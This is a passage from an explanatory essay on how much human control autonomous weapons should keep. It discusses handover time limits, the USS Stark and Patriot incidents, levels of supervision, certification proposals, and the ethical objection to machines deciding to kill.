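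| Fallback | No general rule for a weapon that loses contact | End the engagement if it cannot stay within its limits and nobody answers |

The directive gives the least detail on how a person takes over from a weapon. UN Regulation No. 157 sets warning times for self-driving cars and requires them to check that the driver is attentive, but the directive has no equivalent requirements for weapons and their operators. It also does not limit how many weapons one person may supervise or specify when a weapon may resume automatic fire after a person has stopped it.

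One reason for the difference is that the car regulation deals with one task on one kind of road, whereas the directive covers everything from ships' guns to small drones. Another is that a missile may arrive in less time than any reasonable warning would take. Some weapons probably have more exact rules in their manuals or in classified orders, since publishing how long an operator has to veto a shot could help an enemy. But outsiders then cannot check whether the operator has enough time to understand what she is vetoing.

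Governments have agreed before on a time limit for weapons beyond anyone's control. A Hague convention of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. It also bans torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target. An hour would be far too long for a drone over a town, but the rule does not depend on a radio link, an operator's attention or the meaning of "appropriate".

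## Whether the protocols work where the decision is to kill

Engineers developed adjustable autonomy for rovers, life-support plants and offices, where a bad handover usually wastes time or damages equipment. Their methods assume that:

- the machine has a safe state to fall back on;
- somebody can undo its mistakes;
- designers can measure how good human and machine decisions are;
- nobody is deliberately setting off the trigger;
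- a person has time to take over.

None of these assumptions holds reliably in combat, but the consequences differ greatly between a weapon that searches for targets and one that defends a ship.

### Holding fire as a safe state

For a strike weapon, holding fire is usually safe. If a drone loses its link before the operator has confirmed a truck as a target, it can leave the truck alone, and the army can look for the truck again later.

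When an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, the ship's Phalanx gun, which could fire at missiles automatically, was not in automatic mode. The U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report* gives a timeline of the last minutes. At 21:07 an officer noticed that the jet had changed course, and the crew called the captain but could not find him. At 21:08 they radioed the jet to ask its identity, just as the pilot was firing his second missile, and put Phalanx on standby. A lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the tactical action officer.

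Thirty-seven sailors died in the attack, and the gun never received a command to fire. The captain later said he had kept it in manual mode and had no time to switch it over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. The Pentagon said the jet had fired from 11 to 12 miles away, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in about a minute. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that Phalanx should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, so a fault may have contributed. The Navy's investigation blamed serious command deficiencies. It found that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

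Supporters of autonomous strike weapons can reply that holding fire can also harm people, since a truck that a drone leaves alone may carry rockets that hit a town an hour later. That is a good reason to let a drone finish its attack on a launcher that a person has already confirmed. It is a much weaker reason to let software search for launchers by itself, because then it is uncertain whether the truck is a launcher, and sparing it does harm only if it is.

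### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If Friday, the software assistant in Electric Elves, wrongly cancelled a meeting, its user could arrange another. Scerri and colleagues hoped to build on this in later work by having the software take reversible actions at once and letting the user undo them afterwards. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists reversibility, permissions and whether a person is available among the things that rules for today's software agents must take into account.

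Nobody can reverse a death, but a designer can attach a very large penalty to a wrongful one. In the calendar example, the program asked its user far more often when an unwanted entry was counted as ten times as harmful. The same method suits a strike weapon well because asking and waiting usually do little harm.

On a ship, both mistakes are irreversible. Suppose that failing to fire at a real missile costs 37 lives, as on the *Stark*, and that firing at an airliner costs 290, as on Iran Air flight 655. Suppose also that firing always stops a real missile. If p is the probability that the object is a missile, firing saves lives on average only if:

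37p > 290(1 − p)

This is true when p is above 89%. If the navy counted each of its own sailors' lives double, the threshold would fall to 80%. Engineers can't determine the right weighting by measurement, but somebody has to choose one before the software can calculate anything.

### Quality figures that nobody has

The time-limit rule compares the quality of the person's decision with that of the machine's, but there is very little combat data for estimating either. Patriot made 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign, and two hit friendly aircraft. Even if every engagement had carried the same independent risk, the true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 52%. Crews and software also worked together in those engagements, so the results do not give a separate error rate for either.

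Testing has similar limits. To show with 95% confidence that software fires wrongly less than once in 10,000 opportunities, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without an error, in conditions resembling the next war. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, explains in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that engineers did not know how to predict when a vision program would misidentify something. She shows a program that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but not at odd angles, and overturned vehicles are far more common on a battlefield than on most roads.

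The best reply is that the figures for people are no better. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq that they had mistaken for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings cites an investigation that found 130 human errors behind the accident. An army choosing between software and its crews also only has to know which does better, not their exact error rates. It could find out by running the software silently alongside the crews and comparing their answers.

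That would be worth doing, but the army would learn most about routine cases. Crews seldom meet the ambiguous cases that matter most, and if nobody shoots at an aircraft, it may never become clear what it was going to do.

### A time limit of seconds

Suppose a warship's software reports a possible missile to an officer and decides by itself if she does not answer in time. On a scale where a perfect decision is worth 100, hers is worth 90 and the software's is worth 80. She takes ten seconds to reply on average, so the reply rate is 0.1 a second, and each extra second of waiting adds an expected 0.1 × (90 − 80) = 1 point.

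For the loss from waiting, Scerri and colleagues used an exponential curve in their own worked example, because a long delay is much worse than a short one. A similar curve for the ship is:

W(t) = eᵏᵗ − 1

A larger k means a faster or closer threat. The software should stop waiting when the loss from one more second exceeds the expected gain, which gives a time limit of:

T = (1/k) × ln[0.1 × (Q_H − Q_A)/k]

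Q_H and Q_A are again the quality of the human's and the software's decisions. If the result is negative, the software should not wait. The threats and values of k in this table are invented.

| Threat | k | Delay that costs all 100 points | Best time limit | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow aircraft | 0.05 | 92 s | 60 s | 89.0 |
| Missile detected early | 0.2 | 23 s | 8 s | 83.1 |
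| Missile detected late | 0.5 | 9 s | 1.4 s | 80.4 |

Acting at once is worth 80 in all three cases, so asking the officer helps a great deal with the aircraft but hardly at all with the late missile, where she has only about a 13% chance of answering in time.

The limit also depends heavily on the quality figures. For the missile detected early, it rises to 11.5 seconds if the officer's decision is 20 points better than the software's, and drops to 4.6 seconds if it is 5 points better. If the advantage is 2 points or less, the software should not ask the officer. A navy that knows only that its officers are between 2 and 20 points better therefore cannot use this rule to decide whether to consult them.

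The example also favors the officer by assuming that her answer after one second is as good as her answer after ten. If her hurried answers are worse than the software's, asking her with a very short time limit gives a worse result than not asking her.

A ship's captain in combat may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. In February 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, spoke to CBS about the attacks on shipping in the Red Sea. The Palestine Chronicle quotes him as saying that an anti-ship ballistic missile took about 75 seconds from launch to impact, and that a destroyer's captain had "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot it down.

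### An enemy who can set off the trigger

In combat, a handover of control can benefit an enemy, a problem that doesn't arise when a rover's wheels slip in soft sand. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, warn that users must plan for an adversary who can force a change in the form of human control, for example by jamming.

An enemy could also exploit a trigger based on workload by launching a swarm of cheap drones, giving the crew too many tracks to assess so that the ship's software takes over. Any airliner nearby would then depend on the software to identify it. CBS News (2024) reports that the Navy sometimes fired missiles costing up to $4 million at drones that could cost about $10,000. An attacker could buy 400 of those drones for the price of one $4 million missile.

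One reply is that enemies deceive people too, and that a designer can ensure a suspicious signal can only make the weapon more cautious. If a strike drone always holds fire when it loses its link, an enemy cannot make it choose a target by jamming the link, though some attacks will fail as a result.

A ship cannot use the same rule, because an enemy who knew the rule could disarm the ship by sending the right signal. It is safer for an officer to turn on the automatic mode in advance, based on intelligence from many sources, than for the software to turn it on in response to a measurement the enemy can influence. The officer can still be wrong, but is harder to manipulate with a single jammer or a flock of drones.

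### Whether anyone can take over in time

The fighting in the Red Sea is also the best evidence against the claim that people are too slow. By February 2024, according to CBS News, four American warships had shot down more than a dozen anti-ship ballistic missiles, and crew members often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with what. CBS did not say how much of each engagement the software handled. Still, trained people who expect an attack can evidently make some decisions very quickly.

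Those crews were already alert when they took over, unlike a driver who looks up from a book. The threat was also relatively easy to identify, since few civilian objects approach a ship at five times the speed of sound. Telling a fighter from an airliner is harder, and the crew of USS *Vincennes*, with about four minutes to decide, mistook an airliner for a fighter.

Bainbridge's warning that reliable machines make takeovers harder also applies to weapons. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) notes that researchers call this problem the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

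Staffing is another difference from civil robots. The civil estimate based on neglect time asks how many robots one person can serve, and in the earlier example the answer was four. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Murphy and Burke that starts from safety instead:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

For four drones with one payload each, the formula requires one person per drone, one per payload and a safety officer, or nine people in all. Each has a separate job, such as watching the target or the machine, so nobody has to notice everything. But coordinating nine people takes time, which is a serious drawback if they have only ten seconds.

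### How much thought supervision allows

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks the form of supervision matters more than whether a person is present. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) ranks five arrangements by how well they let people deliberate.

He starts from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking, which is good enough for tennis, and slow deliberation, which takes attention and gets worse under stress. People thinking fast settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous scene, tend to accept whatever a computer suggests and do not consider what evidence is missing. They may think that people loading rakes onto a truck are loading rifles, or that a man shooting at a wolf to protect his goats is a fighter.

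*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) uses nearly the same five levels but matches them to the weapon and its task.

| Level | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A person deliberates about the target before any attack | Ideal | Normal rule |
| 2. A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable with enough time to deliberate | Normal rule |
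| 3. A program picks a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Possible for planned targets, or in predictable places such as the high seas, if the link is too poor for more |
| 4. A program picks a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it | Unacceptable | Possible for purely defensive weapons aimed at objects |
| 5. A program picks a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, unless limits on time and place are so tight that the choice is really a person's |

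Levels 3 and 4 correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's ten-level scale. Sharkey rejects both because the person only reacts to the computer's choice. He cites an experiment by Cummings on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

He also blames the 2003 Patriot shootdowns on hurried vetoes. In some of those incidents, though, an operator had approved the shot, which supports his case against level 3 at least as well as his case against level 4.

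The ranking is persuasive for strike weapons, whose crews can usually take more time. Applied literally to ships, it would forbid Phalanx from firing automatically at a missile, and the attack on the *Stark* shows how dangerous that can be. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this problem by applying levels 1 and 2 by default and letting governments agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Even under an exception, human control must still catch failures before they harm civilians, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death.

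For example, a drone with a poor link might send one picture, which takes far less data than live video, and wait for approval. The person reviewing the picture then has a chance to notice that civilians have arrived. If jamming cuts the link completely, the drone receives no approval and holds fire.

The proposal depends on governments agreeing about the exceptions, and at Geneva in November 2026 they could not even agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The exception for defensive weapons also defines them by what they are meant to hit. That intention did not protect the crew of the Tornado, whose aircraft Patriot classified as a missile.

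### Limits on target, place and time

Boulanin and colleagues, writing for SIPRI and the ICRC, would combine human supervision with two other kinds of control. One restricts the weapon, for instance to certain targets, a small area or a short time. The other restricts its surroundings, as when a navy declares an exclusion zone and keeps civilian ships and aircraft out of it. If an attack comes too fast for people to judge each target, as when many missiles approach a ship, Boulanin and colleagues would tighten both kinds of restriction to compensate.

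Limiting the area a weapon searches and the time it spends there can reduce the risk to civilians considerably. If chance encounters with civilians rise in proportion to both, halving the sides of a square search area and halving the time cuts the expected number of encounters to one-eighth.

An army cannot easily keep civilians out of a town, and a surrendering soldier may still match the description of a target. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect weapons aimed at people to need more human involvement in all circumstances. They also warn that approval can become a formality, and that a weapon whose operator automatically accepts every suggestion is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

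According to Puscas, supervision works only if operators have both good training and a usable interface. The display should show what mode the system is in and when it is nearing the limits of what it can handle, and it should help the operator return to manual control. A simple display may hide complexity that the operator needs to understand. But one expert told Puscas that making sense of a sudden event after a long quiet period is difficult "no matter how good the interface is".

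### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings ran the Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey uses to argue against machine recommendations, but she has drawn almost the opposite lesson from human error. She argues that if people under pressure make poor decisions about targets, putting one of them in charge may not make an attack safer. She would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Senior people would certify in advance that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Engineers would then have to prove that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances.

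Cummings considers this achievable for buildings and bridges. A Tomahawk can fly more than 1,000 miles and hit a well-mapped target to within metres, with no pilot to get tired or frightened. In 2019 she wrote that vision software was too unreliable for moving targets and that people should keep that task for the time being. If software ever proved better than people, however, she thought armies would have a duty to use it. Such software might detect a child in the last seconds of an attack and divert the weapon to explode somewhere less harmful.

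One of her own cases shows a limit of the second part of certification. In 1999 an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had given it the wrong location for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. Even a perfectly certified bomb would have hit the embassy, so the people who choose targets need as much scrutiny as the weapon.

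Armies have deployed autonomous weapons faster than anyone has certified them. A certifying body would need to know how often drones like those in Ukraine hit the wrong target, and how often human pilots do with the same roads, weather and camouflage.

Cummings also wants to end American arms makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. That would give them a reason to test thoroughly, but not a way to test for situations that nobody has foreseen.

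### Authority when a person steps back in

People may need to overrule a weapon even after it has been certified, and *Reentering the Loop*, by Jensen and Sharp, considers how that should work. It was published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. Jensen and Sharp expect armies to use fully autonomous weapons and assume that governments will have confirmed beforehand that these can comply with the law. To show why people should still be able to intervene, they cite a Soviet officer who declined to report an American attack when his computer falsely registered incoming missiles and rated the data as highly reliable.

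Jensen and Sharp place the authority to step in with the chain of command, because commanders answer for what their forces do and cannot fairly answer for a weapon they cannot switch off. That settles who should hold the power in general, but not which of several people may use it in the last ten seconds. In 2003, a director at headquarters gave the order that led a Patriot battery to shoot down an F/A-18, and the battery's own crew might have judged differently. The article also does not specify when the weapon may resume control after somebody has overruled it.

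*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes dropping the word "control" because officers routinely give subordinates orders and let them decide how to carry them out. Comparing robots to subordinates works for delegating tasks but is less helpful for responsibility, since a subordinate who shoots the wrong person can be questioned by a commander and punished by a court.

Jensen and Sharp also worry that people will defer to the machine. The better its record, the harder it is for an officer to trust her own judgement over the machine's. They want armies to encourage justified interventions and to hold nobody responsible for a reasonable one that turns out badly. But they would hold a person responsible for an unjustified override that led to worse results.

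Inquiries into mistaken overrides could discourage useful ones. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is about to hit a civilian vehicle. If she overrides it and is wrong, she may face an inquiry. If she does nothing and the vehicle is civilian, she can point out that the army certified the software. Unless her failure to act would be examined just as closely, the safest choice for her is not to intervene.

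### Whether a machine should decide a death at all

None of these proposals satisfies people who object to a machine making the decision to kill. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, asks whether it is ever desirable for a machine to decide if a human lives or dies. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, Christof Heyns, then a United Nations investigator, argued in 2013 that human dignity requires that only people decide to take life. More accurate targeting or a faster handover of control does not answer this objection. A soldier can recognise an enemy as a person and decide to spare him. Software matches a pattern, and even when it kills the right person, nobody has decided that this particular person should die.

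The strongest reply is that outcomes for civilians should settle the matter. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might follow the laws of war better than people do, because they feel no fear or anger. Suppose that a machine killed six civilians where human crews would have killed ten. Insisting on human crews would then mean four more deaths, and the victims would benefit little from a person having thought about them. Most armies accept shells and bombs, which kill people nobody has looked at. A person who approves a target in two seconds because a computer suggested it doesn't show the victim much respect either.

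The reply depends on evidence that does not yet exist. Total harm to civilians also depends on how many attacks there are. If a weapon kills 30% fewer civilians per attack but is so cheap and safe for its owner that attacks become twice as common, 40% more civilians die. Cummings herself acknowledges that such weapons might make governments less inclined towards diplomacy. The argument also gives soldiers little reason to accept such weapons. They are lawful targets until they surrender, and they have as much interest as anyone in facing an enemy who can change his mind.

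Public opinion may favour the objection. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, hypothesised that support would be lowest for fully autonomous lethal force. But a majority can be wrong about ethics, and might change its mind if machines proved much safer.

The two sides disagree more about attack than about defence. When Phalanx fires at a missile, it kills no one unless it has mistaken an aircraft for a missile, so the objection from dignity hardly applies, and the crew could die if it held fire. The objection applies in full to a drone searching a road for soldiers, and the drone can usually hold fire. An army that let software fire at missiles but required a person to choose every human target would therefore lose little defensive protection, though it would miss some attacks when nobody could communicate with the drone.
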